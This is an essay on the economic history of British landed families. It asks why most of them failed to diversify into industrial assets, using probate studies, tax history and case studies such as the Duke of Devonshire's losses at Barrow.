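# Why incumbent wealth holders failed to diversify into the assets of new economic eras

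## What counts as failing to diversify

Before the Industrial Revolution began in the later eighteenth century, most of Britain's great fortunes consisted of land. The landowning families also governed the country, and nobody was better placed to buy into the new industries, because they had capital, credit and seats in Parliament. Yet by the early twentieth century, most of the largest fortunes belonged to manufacturers, merchants and financiers.

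As late as 1880 fewer than 5,000 landowners still held more than half of all land, according to figures that Doepke and Zilibotti, in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, collect from earlier historians. The historian Evans gives a starker count for 1873, with 7,000 people owning over 80% of the United Kingdom. Yet the top of the wealth table changed hands. Of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 with more than £1 million, 95% were landowners; of the 273 who died as millionaires between 1900 and 1939, only 7% were. (The 7% may be too low, because official valuations at death left out land under family settlements until 1926.)

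Few of the new industrialists came from landed families. In François Crouzet's study of the founders of large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, which Doepke and Zilibotti cite, 2.3% came from the peerage or gentry. These groups made up about 1.4% of the population, so they were somewhat overrepresented among founders relative to their numbers and underrepresented only relative to their wealth.

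People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. If machines take over much paid work, a household's income will depend on what it owns, and the owners of today's assets may not own tomorrow's. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026) argues for a "wages-to-wealth ladder". *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) sorts the main schemes for sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work.

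### The people and the assets

An incumbent is a person or family whose wealth lies in the leading assets of the older economy when a new one arises. In Britain the incumbents were the hereditary peers, who held titles from baron up to duke, and the landed gentry, who ranked below them and lived mainly on rents.

Historians disagree about how much land made a family gentry. Evans uses a range of 300 to 3,000 acres, which covers about 12,000 families with 26% of the land. Lawrence Stone set the minimum for a "landed estate" at 2,000 acres, which Rothery notes critics thought too high for a study of landed society as a whole. A manufacturer who bought 1,000 acres would count as landed by Evans's measure but not by Stone's, so the threshold partly determines how much old and new wealth appear to have mixed.

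Land rent is what a tenant pays the owner to use the land, usually a sum fixed in advance. The tenant runs the farm and keeps what is left. An owner who lives on such income without managing the business that produces it is a rentier, as many landowners were.

The new economy offered other kinds of property, including shares and bonds. A share is part ownership of a company. Its holder receives any dividends the company pays, and gains or loses as the company's prospects change. A bond is a loan at a stated rate of interest, so if the borrower's profits triple, its shareholders gain but its bondholders collect the same interest as before.

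Diversification means spreading wealth over assets that are unlikely all to lose value together. A landowner who sold a farm and bought government bonds had diversified, but the criticism of landowners is that they failed to invest in industry. Industrial rents are harder to classify, and a count of company shares would miss them. Peers who owned blast furnaces and mills often leased them to tenants rather than running them. A flat rent from a mill gave the owner some income from manufacturing but little of its growth, at least until the lease ran out, whereas a mining rent charged by the ton rose with output.

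### A short British timeline

The Duke of Bridgewater's canal, which carried coal from Worsley to Manchester, opened in 1761, and promoters built many more over the next six decades. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and investors rushed into railway shares in the 1840s.

Land did well over this period. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, on a series that Doepke and Zilibotti cite, with most of the rise coming before 1815 and after 1850. British farm prices, rents and land values then fell from the 1870s to the 1890s, during the agricultural depression. Rents dropped 27% between 1878 and 1910 but were still more than double their 1790 level. A second series, which adjusts for changes in the general price level, has a smaller rise and a sharper fall.

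Many families held their estates under strict settlement, which gave each heir the income for life but limited his power to sell. During the depression, the *Settled Land Act 1882* let the heir in possession sell most of the land, but the proceeds had to go into a list of permitted uses, and the settlement still governed who would inherit them. In 1894, still during the depression, the government introduced estate duty, the modern form of death duties, at a top rate of 8% on estates above £1 million. By 1920 the top rate had reached 40%.

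Large sales of land began around 1910 and peaked just after the First World War. In 1921 the *Estates Gazette*, a property journal, reported that about a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. The conference paper *England Changing Hands* equates this to some 6 to 8 million acres, "if accurate". That caution is fair, because England and Wales cover about 37 million acres, so even 8 million would be nearer a fifth. The acreage sold also doesn't show what the sellers did with the money. A family that sold in 1919 may have been cutting back or finally diversifying.

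### Four outcomes that people confuse

Writers on the decline of the landed class often run together four things that can happen separately.

A family's absolute wealth may fall, so that it can buy less than it could two generations earlier. Such a fall is hard to find among landowners as a class for most of the nineteenth century, because rents held up, although many individual families got into financial trouble by overspending or borrowing.

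A family's share of all private wealth may fall even while the family grows richer. Doepke and Zilibotti set out to explain this kind of decline when they describe middle-class industrialists replacing the aristocracy. They cite Peter Lindert's estimates that the average estate of a gentleman was more than three times that of a merchant or industrial capitalist in 1810, but 16% smaller by 1875. These figures compare average estates rather than shares of wealth. Rents were close to their peak in 1875, so the later collapse of farm incomes cannot have caused merchants and industrialists to overtake gentlemen, however much it sped up what followed.

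A family's portfolio may stay in the old assets. Only this one of the four outcomes counts as a failure to diversify, and it is the hardest to observe because it requires a list of what the family owned. The total value of an estate at death doesn't show which assets the family held, and a count of who founded firms would miss a landowner who put money into a cotton mill that somebody else founded and ran.

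A family may also lose political power, though not necessarily when it loses its wealth. Most hereditary peers kept the right to sit in the House of Lords until an Act of 1999, according to the House of Lords Library. Up to 92 stayed on under an exception, which Parliament abolished in an Act that received royal assent on 18 March 2026. The peers' influence had shrunk long before they lost their seats. Still, a peer could lose his fortune in the 1920s and keep his seat, or lose his seat in 1999 and remain very rich.

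A duke who sold half his land in 1919 and bought shares in a wide range of companies would count as a failure if measured by how much land he kept, but as a success if measured by how well he diversified his portfolio. His absolute wealth, wealth share and political power could each have risen or fallen.

### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a family earns 4% a year on its wealth and spends an amount equal to 3% of it. Its wealth grows by 1% a year. Suppose the nation's wealth grows by 2.5%. Write r for the family's return, c for its spending as a fraction of its wealth, and g for national growth. After t years the family's share equals its starting share multiplied by

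((1 + r − c) / (1 + g))^t

Over 50 years, these numbers give (1.01 / 1.025)^50, or about 0.48. The family's share of the national total has fallen by more than half, even though the family is 64% richer than when it began. This happened without a crash, a foolish purchase, or a year in which the family spent more than it earned.

If the return varies instead, £100 reinvested in full for 50 years becomes about £711 at 4% and about £1,842 at 6%. A difference of two percentage points, which would hardly show in a single year's accounts, multiplies the final sum by 2.6. The table compares the effects of thrift and returns, with the family's wealth and its share of national wealth both starting at 100 and national wealth growing at 2.5% a year.

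| Return | Spending | Wealth after 50 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 164 | 48 |
| 4% | 1.5% | 344 | 100 |
| 4% | nothing | 711 | 207 |
| 6% | 3% | 438 | 128 |
| 6% | nothing | 1,842 | 536 |

A family could keep all its wealth in the old 4% asset and still hold its share by spending less. If it instead moved everything into the new 6% asset but raised its spending to 5%, it would end up exactly where the original landowner did. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of a bad portfolio, since it may equally result from the spending of a large household. Taxes and division among heirs also reduce each heir's share, much as extra spending does.

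A small early investment in a new asset can also grow into a large share of the portfolio. If the family puts £20 of its £100 into the 6% asset, leaves £80 at 4% and touches neither, it has about £937 after 50 years, and the new asset makes up 39% of the total. Anyone who looked only at the final portfolio would overestimate how boldly the family had invested.

The 6% return is a generous assumption. It implies that anyone with money could safely earn the higher return, but many canals and railways returned less than their shareholders expected, and many mills had no shares to sell.

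### Six explanations and what each would lead one to observe

Suppose that landed portfolios did stay mostly in land. Historians and economists have offered six main reasons.

- The law held owners in place, because strict settlement stopped them selling. In that case sales should rise soon after 1882, and families with unsettled land, which was theirs to sell or leave as they liked, should have moved into other assets earlier than their neighbours.
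- Land was illiquid, meaning slow and costly to sell at a fair price, above all when many owners wanted to sell at once. Sales should then bunch in years when buyers had money, rather than in the years when owners most needed to get out.
- Land brought status, in the form of county rank, sport and political influence, and owners accepted a lower return in exchange. Buyers should have paid more for land than its rents alone could justify, and that premium should have shrunk as acres stopped bringing influence.
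- Owners lacked information about industrial firms or disliked the risk. One would expect them to buy what they could judge, such as government bonds, railway debt and mines under their own fields, and to leave distant factories alone.
- Their preferences differed, because families raised on rents learned to enjoy leisure and to save little. Relatives with no estate to look after should then have avoided business too, and borrowed money should have gone on consumption.
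- Ownership of the new firms was closed, because founders grew them out of retained profits and sold few shares to outsiders. Rich outsiders of every kind should have missed the gains, a London merchant with no links to the trade as much as a duke.

All six explanations are consistent with landowners holding little industrial property, so that fact doesn't help in choosing between them. The useful evidence comes from people to whom one explanation applies and another does not.

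Younger sons are a good example, since they usually had no estate to tie them down. Doepke and Zilibotti look at the careers of Cambridge graduates, most of whom they take to be landowners' sons. Their figures show none in banking or business before 1850, and 2% in banking and 5% in business between 1850 and 1899. This counts against the legal explanation, because settling an estate on the eldest son did not prevent his brothers from entering trade. It fits the preference explanation, and it fits the status explanation nearly as well, since Doepke and Zilibotti concede that personal taste and social pressure are hard to tell apart in practice. But the figures cover careers rather than investments, and a clergyman could own railway shares. The sample is also skewed, because a young man headed for banking or business had little reason to go to Cambridge.

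Borrowing provides another test of whether the law kept landowners from diversifying. Owners who could not sell their land could often mortgage it, and one observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. If the law had been the only obstacle, a good part of that money should have gone into canals and railways. Doepke and Zilibotti, drawing on the historian John Beckett, report that it usually covered the gap between a family's income and its spending. This counts against the law as a complete explanation, but it does less to separate the other explanations, because even a thrifty and well-informed owner might have refused to risk the family estate by borrowing against it to buy railway shares.

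## What British peers and gentry left at death

Historians have usually traced the decline of the British landed class to the fall in farm prices in the 1870s. F. M. L. Thompson set out this account in 1963, and John Beckett developed it in 1986 and David Cannadine in 1990. Cheap imported food pushed down rents, death duties took a growing part of what remained, and families sold their estates. Thompson wrote that many landowners had lost a large part of their farm income by the late 1890s, and that some had lost half. Cannadine described the landowners of the late 1870s to the late 1930s as "a failing and fragmenting class".

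None of the three thought that every family declined. Beckett found that in 1980 half of the large landowners still held all or much of their family's core estate from a century earlier. Cannadine thought the richest grandees had bought a wide range of company shares from the 1880s onward. Thompson suspected that other aristocrats had done the same, but admitted that nobody had yet documented it properly. The evidence consisted of private letters, the ledgers of particular estates, newspaper reports of sales, and guesses at later wealth based on the acreage a family owned in the 1870s. It was so patchy that a historian could find examples of ruined or thriving aristocrats to support almost any argument.

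For *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Matthew Bond and Julien Morton collected the official valuations of what hereditary peers left at death, rather than relying on individual examples. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024), they compared those valuations with land prices, tax rates and the fortunes of the rich in general. They found no decline in the peers' wealth during the agricultural depression.

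### What a probate value counts

Probate is the legal authority to carry out a will. Since 1858 a central probate register for England and Wales has listed everyone who left more than a minimum sum, with a single value for each estate before debts and funeral costs are deducted. Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class?*, digitised the entries from 1892 to 1992 and considers them the best source on individual English wealth in that period, despite large omissions. The omissions include much of what landowners owned.

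| Property | Before the 1890s | 1890s to 1925 | After 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, bonds and cash owned outright | counted | counted | counted |
| Land owned outright | left out | counted | counted |
| Land under a family settlement | left out | left out | counted, as a separate figure |
| Shares and bonds held in a settlement or trust | left out | left out | left out |
| Property given away before death | left out | left out | left out |

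(Historians give dates between 1892 and 1898 for the inclusion of land owned outright.)

The fourth row matters most for the question of diversification. If a family sold settled farms in 1919 and its trustees bought railway bonds with the proceeds, the family had diversified, but the bonds would never appear in a probate value. The farms would have appeared from 1926 if the family had kept them.

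Bond and Morton exclude settled wealth even after 1925 to keep their figures consistent over time. They argue that personal wealth still reflects the wider estate, because an heir received the income from settled property and could save it. They add that excluding settled wealth understates what peers had, which makes it harder to show that they stayed rich. This is a fair defence of their findings on how much wealth peers kept, but a weaker defence of their findings on land prices.

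### A late decline

Bond and Morton found estate values for 3,074 (77%) of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. The rest include peers who had emigrated, had too little to need probate, or had put their wealth in trusts, and others whose estates went through Scottish or Irish procedures. The missing peers therefore include both the poorest and some of the best advised.

Bond and Morton adjust each value for prices to show what the estate would buy in 2018. They separately scale it to national output per head to show how the peer stood relative to a growing economy.

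Peers left an average of about £11.9 million in 2018 prices over the whole period. Writing in The Conversation, Bond and Morton put the average at over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Only the richest peers shared in the recent recovery, though the median peer was a millionaire in 2018 prices in every decade. Averages for single years are unreliable because the sample has only about 19 deaths a year, so one duke can move the figure. The average was £1.5 million in 1971 and £70.5 million in 2016.

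The price of farmland fell by almost two-thirds between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Over the same years, peers' probate values rose in real terms and held steady relative to output per head. By this measure, the older account dates the start of the decline in peers' wealth about forty years too early.

To find when the decline started, Bond and Morton used a test for structural breaks, which identifies the year that best divides a series into periods that behave differently. The break comes in 1868 when they order the peers by year of birth, in 1922 by the year each man took his title, and in 1935 by year of death. These dates describe much the same people, since a peer born in 1868 would have been 54 in 1922 and 67 in 1935, plausible ages to inherit and to die. The price-adjusted series by year of death has another break in 1889, but values rose after it. Bond and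 Morton prefer the year of taking the title because it separates men who inherited before the decline from those who inherited during it.

Their 2022 article dates the start of serious decline later still, to the Second World War. The dates differ partly because governments between the wars gave peerages to businessmen much richer than the old landed peers. These new fortunes kept the average up while the older families' wealth was already declining.

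Businessmen also began to enter the peerage in numbers in the 1880s and 1890s, and their wealth could have made it look as though peers came through the agricultural depression when they had not. But when Bond and Morton sorted titles by age, they found that holders of old and new titles alike grew richer in that period. They also found that holders of the richer titles created after 1884 later lost more than holders of older ones, until the gap between them closed. This counts against blaming the decline on landed habits, because families with business money lost more.

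Evidence from a much larger group also supports this for the earlier years. Noble (2024), in *Social capital and elite persistence in late Victorian and Edwardian England*, linked records of 2.2 million wealth-holders to genealogies of titled families. The descendants of any rich group tend to move back towards the average, but titled families moved towards a higher level than other wealthy families did. Noble also found that the aristocracy had long admitted newly rich families in a controlled way, so the aristocracy of 1910 included families that had not belonged to it in 1860.

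### Farmland prices and the richest 1%

The 2024 study also regresses each peer's probate value on a time trend, the average price of farmland while he held the title, the top rate of inheritance tax when he took the title and when he died, and the wealth of the richest 1% of the population. Each coefficient gives the percentage change in a peer's wealth associated with a 1% change in that variable, holding the others fixed.

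For farmland, the price-adjusted coefficient is 0.14 in the simplest model, −0.50 when tax rates are added and 0.20 when the wealth of the top 1% is added too. Bond and Morton conclude that peers' wealth had no link with land values, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The last has a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. At 0.6, a 10% fall in farmland prices would go with a 6% fall in a peer's personal wealth. It is also common for estimates to change sign as variables are added when those variables trend together, as land prices, tax rates and the calendar year do here.

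Peers' wealth is more firmly linked to that of the rich in general. After adjusting for prices, it moved almost in proportion to the average wealth of the top 1%, with a coefficient of 0.91. Bond and Morton take this to mean that peers lost wealth because they were rich rather than because they were peers. When peers' wealth is measured relative to output per head, however, the coefficient on the top 1%'s share of wealth is 1.66, so a 10% fall in that share went with a fall of about 16% in peers' relative wealth.

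Cummins estimates that the share of wealth held by the top 1% fell from 73% to 20% between 1892 and 1992. A family that kept pace with this group, with a fortune at a constant multiple of the group's average, would have seen its share of all private wealth fall by almost three-quarters, even before allowing for population growth. Such a loss is therefore not evidence of whether the family held farms or company shares.

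The families in the top 1% change over time, because an heir who squanders his fortune drops out and someone richer replaces him, but a peer keeps his title even if he becomes poor. In The Conversation, Bond and Morton call the peerage a closed shop with no mobility into it, and so find its persistence remarkable. Their own evidence on business peers shows that it was less closed than that, at least until governments largely stopped creating hereditary titles.

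An average also does not show who was richest. The Economic History Society's *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'* ranks the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster seventh and eighth by taxable income in 1928. Bedford's income was £360,000, while the shipping magnate Sir John Ellerman, whose father was an immigrant corn broker, had more than four times as much. About 90% of the named millionaires had business fortunes. James Williamson, who was second on the list, made his money from linoleum. He was also the first Baron Ashton, so a study of peers' wealth would count his fortune as aristocratic.

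### Lost wealth and hidden wealth after 1920

Bond and Morton attribute most of the decline to the post-war tax regime. The Finance Act 1919 raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40% in 1920. Peers who took their titles after that year left an average of nearly £10 million less at death, in 2018 prices, than those who took them before. The drop was just over £57 million when scaled to output per head.

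The higher top rate can't have directly caused the whole drop. An heir who would have kept £80 of every £100 under the old top rate kept £60 under the new one, a quarter less, and that rate applied only to the part of an estate above the top threshold. The drop of nearly £10 million was almost half of the £20 million or so that peers had been leaving in the early twentieth century. Some estates passed twice in quick succession and were taxed twice, but other things must have contributed. The men who inherited after 1920 also lived through the inter-war slump and another war, and many of them died when the top rate was 65% or more. It eventually reached 80%. A break in 1920 reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

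Bond and Morton try to separate the mechanisms by using the tax rates when a peer inherited and when he died. A high rate at inheritance would have reduced what he received, while a high rate at death would have given him a reason to move property out of his estate beforehand or to accumulate less. Once the model includes the top 1%, the rate at inheritance no longer has a detectable effect, perhaps because the same tax also reduced the fortunes of other rich people. A higher rate at death is still associated with lower wealth relative to output per head, but in the price-adjusted version the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Bond and Morton interpret the association as tax avoidance, which may well be right, although the evidence depends on which adjustment one prefers.

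Cummins (2022), in *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, estimates that elite families hid about 35% of their inheritance. "Hidden" means missing from the probate record, so the estimate includes legal trusts and gifts as well as illegal evasion. It also includes money left to charity, which the families did give up.

Cummins (2019), in *Hidden Wealth*, an earlier version of the study, sets out the method. It follows rare surnames, those with fewer than 100 holders in the 1881 census, as a stand-in for families. Cummins adds up what each surname group declared at death between 1892 and 1920, when tax was low and people had little reason to hide anything. Dividing the total W by 28 gives a yearly flow, which then grows at the return r that a portfolio of that size would have earned after income tax:

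expected wealth in year t = (W / 28) × (1 + r₁₉₂₀) × (1 + r₁₉₂₁) × … × (1 + r₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Cummins treats any shortfall in a family's declared wealth that wartime destruction and death duties don't explain as hidden wealth. One anonymous aristocratic family declared £12.4 million in 2015 prices across four deaths before 1920. By 1980–1992 it appeared to be hiding about 94% of what it should have inherited.

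The weak point is Cummins's assumption that, across a group of families, heirs' spending from capital roughly matched the new wealth they added. If the method projects 3% annual growth in a fortune but the heirs' spending holds growth to 2%, after 50 years they would have (1.02 / 1.03)^50, or 61%, of the projected sum. The missing 39% would look like concealment even if they had hidden nothing. The estimate also depends on the details of the calculation, and was about 20% in the earlier version.

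The shortfall appears just as high taxes arrive, and Cummins replies in LSE's *English dynasties hiding 35 per cent of inherited wealth* (2022) that only the very naive would think so many families had suddenly become poorer by coincidence. Surnames with more hidden wealth also appear more often in leaked records of offshore companies and trusts, even after he adjusts for declared wealth, and extravagance wouldn't explain that. A good part of the missing wealth therefore probably still existed.

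If the peers also hid 35% of their wealth, their average of £5 million after the Second World War would represent about £7.7 million of actual wealth, still more than 60% below the earlier £20 million. This estimate is rough because Cummins studied rich surnames in general, and landed families may have hidden more or less than others.

### The gentry of three counties

The best figures for landowners below the peerage come from Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*. He traced 250 landowners from 124 families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire, each with at least £1,000 a year in land rents in 1873. He chose the families from a list made that year, so people who bought estates later could not enter the sample and raise the average. However, the sample leans towards the richer gentry.

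Together the 250 left over £19 million in unsettled wealth, an average of about £78,000, with individual sums ranging from £5 to £1.6 million. Rothery describes the amounts as relatively stable over time, apart from a marked rise among those who died between 1910 and 1919. He tentatively links this rise to the great land sales of those years.

A few large estates drive both the average and its rise. The ten richest men left £7.2 million, and without them the average falls to about £51,000. Six of the ten died between 1910 and 1919, and they account for £4.3 million of the £6.4 million left in that decade. The other 39 landowners who died in those years left an average of about £53,000, hardly more than usual. Rothery thinks that one of the six, Sir Richard Sutton, had a million pounds to his name only because his death at 27 revealed property that earlier settlements had concealed. The land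 sales may have made some ordinary gentry richer on paper, but these totals show little sign of it. Rothery also does not adjust the sums for inflation, and prices roughly doubled during the First World War, so a figure that stayed steady across the war represents a loss in real terms.

For twelve landowners who died between 1926 and 1935, the register lists settled and unsettled wealth separately. Settled property made up 82% of their combined total of £1.13 million. The average of the individual percentages is lower, at 72%, because the largest estates were mostly settled. Individual shares ranged from 34% for T. Kekewich of Devon to 94% for A. Smith of Hertfordshire. Kekewich left the most unsettled wealth of the twelve, £56,402, and Smith left less than half as much. With settled land included, however, Smith was worth £382,349 and Kekewich £85,177. Ranking the two by unsettled wealth,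 the only kind counted before 1926, would put Kekewich ahead of Smith.

Rothery finds the settled proportion lower than one might expect and takes this as evidence of reasonable diversification, "or at least possibilities for diversification". The second phrase is safer, because property outside a settlement could still be land, such as a farm a man owned outright. The evidence also covers only twelve people, and nine more who died in the same years have no such double entry.

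### From totals to portfolios

Both sets of authors infer that landowners had moved into other assets. Bond and Morton go further, arguing from the fact that peers' wealth held up while farmland prices collapsed that peers had diversified out of land by the mid-nineteenth century.

The argument would be strong if probate values had included the farmland, but they did not. A peer might have £800,000 in settled farmland and £200,000 in government bonds in his own name, a split close to that of Rothery's twelve. If farmland then lost 60% of its price, his land would be worth £320,000 and his total fortune would fall from £1 million to £520,000, but his probate value would still be £200,000. Probate values for men like him would show no link with farmland prices, even though the men had diversified very little.

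Bond and Morton answer that land should affect personal estates indirectly, through the income it paid. Among the gentry Rothery studied, those with larger rents in 1873 generally left more unsettled wealth too, which gives this argument some support. If rents fell, heirs should have saved less, and their personal estates should have shrunk within a generation. Peers' personal estates grew instead, among holders of both old and new titles, which is evidence that many had other income or had cut their spending. But rents fell much less than land prices, and a personal fortune built up over decades would respond slowly to lower rents.

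The other income need not have come from new industries. Farmland prices don't measure the value of London property or coal seams, and a peer who owned either could withstand the agricultural depression while owning only land. Bonds would also have protected him from falling rents without giving him a share in the growth of industrial firms.

A rise in probate values before the 1890s is ambiguous, because it could reflect diversification, saving or a legacy. Probate values then included shares but not land, so a landowner who sold an unsettled farm for £50,000 and bought shares added £50,000 to his probate value without becoming any richer.

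The records also start only in 1858, 28 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened and after the rush into railway shares had ended. For a peer who died that year with £300,000 in personal property, the register would show the same figure whether he had held canal shares since his youth or bought government stock the month before.

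## What landed families bought

Historians use family papers, such as ledgers, share registers and letters to brokers, to find out what landowners held. These papers survive for far fewer people than probate values do, but they often give the date and size of a purchase.

### Coal, canals and docks

The best-documented early investors put their money into their own land. The third Duke of Bridgewater owned coal mines at Worsley and built his canal to carry the coal to market, according to the University of Salford's *Duke of Bridgewater*. His agent, John Gilbert, ran both the mines and the canal for him. Shilston (2012) says the Duke's debts peaked at £364,000 in 1786, 25 years after the canal opened, when his profits still did not quite cover the interest of £17,258 a year. By his death in 1803 the canals were very profitable, and his shares in a separate company, the Trent and Mersey Canal,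 had risen fifteenfold, but most of his earnings still went on paying off debt.

Over the next thirty years his nephew, the future first Duke of Sutherland, drew £2,243,017 from the trust that held the Bridgewater business, or about £75,000 a year, though he had built none of it. He also held shares in the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which competed with the canal. The shares were a hedge, an asset that pays more when its owner's other income falls. When he died in 1833, one son inherited the canal income and the other the railway shares, which ended the hedge. The family also spent heavily. *An Anatomy of the Sutherland Fortune* (1979) lists at least five great houses and one of Europe's finest private art collections.

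Other landowners held canal shares without running the canal. Sir Roger Newdigate, an "estate owner and coalmaster" (White 1972, *Economic Growth in Eighteenth Century Warwickshire*), invested in the Oxford Canal. The history site Forging Modernity reports that by 1790 he was apparently getting back his whole stake every year. That is hard to believe, because the canal only reached Oxford that January, and in 1829, when it was long established, it was paying 32%. That was still a high return for anyone who had paid the original £100 a share, but a buyer in 1829 paid £670 and earned 4.8%.

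The second Marquess of Bute built a dock at Cardiff that opened in 1839. He had inherited debts of £62,500 and owed £493,887 when he died in 1848, according to the encyclopedia article *John Crichton Stuart, 2nd Marquess of Bute*. Including the cost of the dock and extra land, he probably spent much more on his Glamorgan estates than he received from them. In 1844 he wrote that he thought "well of the prospects of my income in the distance", but most of the traffic came after his death. *Bute Docks*, an article in the online British industrial history Grace's Guide, records coal exports of 2 million tons by 1862.

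His heirs gradually left the business. According to The National Archives, they began selling urban land in 1909 and then sold their collieries, and the Great Western Railway absorbed the docks in 1922. By 1947 the family's inheritance in the county was Cardiff Castle and its 434-acre park. Because the family had sold much of this property, it had money to invest elsewhere.

The Earl of Dudley seems to have mined much of his coal himself. Grace's Guide's *Earl of Dudley's Collieries* lists eight places in the West Midlands where he owned working collieries in 1880. Raybould (1970), in *The Dudley estate*, dates the estate's rise and decline to between 1774 and 1947, when the state took over the coal mines.

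Leasing minerals to a mining company required much less of the owner. On the Earl of Carnarvon's Shelford estate in Nottinghamshire, total rents rose from a little over £10,000 in 1919 to £16,675 in 1924, as one colliery's rent more than doubled. The Winns of Nostell, in Yorkshire, had heavily mortgaged their land by the late 1850s, and Cross (2015) describes how Rowland Winn restored the family's finances by exploiting the minerals on their estates.

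Most landowners with income from coal had inherited the coal. A Norfolk landowner with the same money and attitudes had none to dig, so mineral income is poor evidence that a family chose to move out of farming. Bridgewater and Bute, however, did choose to invest in coal, borrowing several times what most gentry families were worth to get it to market.

Urban land raises the same difficulty. According to his obituary, Sir Richard Sutton, who died in 1918, owned 13,000 acres in the country and property in several Mayfair streets, which together produced about £100,000 a year. At about £1 an acre, the country land would have produced only about an eighth of that. He had inherited the estate as a baby, and Rothery traces its growth to generations of purchases and marriages.

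### Railways

Railways gave landowners without coal a way into the new economy. One such landowner was the second Earl of Leicester, who owned the Holkham estate in Norfolk. His family had avoided the stock market for 120 years. Dale (2012) recounts in *Paternalism in Crisis* that an earlier Earl lost £37,928 in 1720 when South Sea Company shares collapsed.

Leicester helped form the Wells and Fakenham Railway in 1853, and by 1855 he held £11,640 of its shares, about a sixth of its capital. He stood to gain from a local line through dividends and through better transport for his tenants, which could support his rents. A poor dividend would therefore not by itself have made the railway a poor investment for him, as it would have for a shareholder in London. He later bought into larger companies, and by the 1870s he had £49,763 in British railways, including the Great Western and the London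 and North Western.

The third Duke of Sutherland built a 17-mile railway at his own expense from Golspie to Helmsdale, in the far north of Scotland, with a private station for his castle. Farnworth, who writes on railway history, reports that the Highland Railway operated the line from its completion in 1871 and bought it from the Duke in 1884. From 1868 the Duke also spent money trying to turn Highland waste into arable fields that would bring in more rent. Tindley, in *'The Iron Duke'*, judges the scheme a technical and financial failure. *The Sutherland Estate, c.1860-1914* attributes his willingness to experiment to a fortune that did not depend on the Highland estate. Canal income had helped build that fortune, and he put some of it back into farmland just before farm prices fell.

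### The Duke of Devonshire at Barrow

The seventh Duke of Devonshire went much further into industry, and lost heavily. In 1843 he and the Duke of Buccleuch took a leading part in launching the Furness Railway, to carry their slate and iron ore to the coast at Barrow, then a village. When he inherited the dukedom in 1858 he owed £1 million, nearly all of it run up by relatives, and he hoped to pay it off with profits from Barrow. He invested in the town's steelworks, docks, shipyard, and flax and jute mill.

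The plan worked for a time. Dale, drawing on research by David Cannadine, puts the Duke's income in 1874 at £310,000, of which £169,000 came from dividends. Barrow supplied 90% of the dividends, so about half his income depended on one town.

Then American demand for steel rails collapsed, cheaper foreign ore undercut Barrow's, and the town had built docks far larger than it could use. The Duke kept the firms running by buying shares that nobody else wanted. His family owned 29% of the shipbuilding company in 1872 and 96% in 1886, by which time the shares were almost worthless. Dale's figures for the shipyard and the mill add up to more than £800,000 of the family's money. A syndicate took over the shipyard in 1887 and switched it to warships, and the mill closed in 1893. The Duke died in 1891 with debts of about £2 million, twice the debt he had started with.

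Chatsworth's own history, *9th Duke of Devonshire*, attributes the sale of rare books in 1912 and of Devonshire House in London in 1919 to these debts and to death duties of more than half a million pounds. J. D. Marshall, a historian of the district, thought the Duke had gained more from Barrow than he lost, once his mining royalties were counted, but Dale finds this unfathomable. The doubled debt is strong evidence for Dale's view, but a full account would also have to add up thirty years of dividends and royalties.

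Historians also disagree about how actively the Duke ran these businesses. Cannadine has him "hovering in the background" while managers built the town, whereas Sidney Pollard describes him as an active manager. Dale agrees with Pollard and argues that the Duke kept paying out of a landlord's sense of duty after advisers had urged him to stop. A landlord who feels such a duty may be a worse investor than an indifferent shareholder, who would have sold.

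The Duke had moved a large part of his income out of farming, but he had not diversified very well. The railway carried ore for the steelworks and the docks shipped the steel, so the Barrow firms tended to fail together. They also failed in the same years his farm tenants were asking for lower rents. He had other urban investments, and Chatsworth's *7th Duke of Devonshire* mentions heavy spending on the seaside town of Eastbourne.

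### The Williams family

John Michael Williams, who died in 1880, was the richest of the landowners in Rothery's study of three counties, with £1.6 million. He owned land in Devon, Cornwall and south Wales worth £13,392 a year, and lived at Caerhays Castle in Cornwall. His family made their money in mining, bought their estates in the mid-eighteenth century and carried on mining afterwards, so he is not an example of a squire who moved into industry.

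In the 1840s Williams held £90,000 of shares in a railway from Plymouth to Falmouth. Rothery puts the return at 4%. Williams later put £35,000 into the Cornish Bank as a partner and withdrew it before the bank went into liquidation in 1879. He also owned 1,210 shares in the New York Central Railway. After his death his executors invested £15,000 in the Peel River Land and Mineral Company, a colonial venture.

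Williams divided his land almost equally between his two sons, as a businessman might, whereas gentry usually left most of theirs to one. The elder son, Michael, sold the family's interests in the Morfa smelting works in south Wales and moved to a country house in Devon. He remained involved in business as a director of local railway companies. When he died in 1889 he left only £43,470, probably because his father's fortune had gone into a trust. Over two generations the family had moved from running a smelting works towards living on investments.

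Rothery pieced much of this together from notices in *The Times*, because no collection of the family's papers seems to survive. The railway and bank holdings come to £125,000, less than a tenth of what Williams left, and nobody knows what most of the rest was.

### Bonds and foreign securities

Leicester's register of investments is much fuller. Between 1870 and 1878 he put £51,533 into four Indian railway companies. The authorities in India guaranteed investors in such companies a minimum return, usually 5%, so the stock behaved much like a bond. Farming was still profitable, and his purchases of securities in the 1870s equalled only 12% of the estate's total income.

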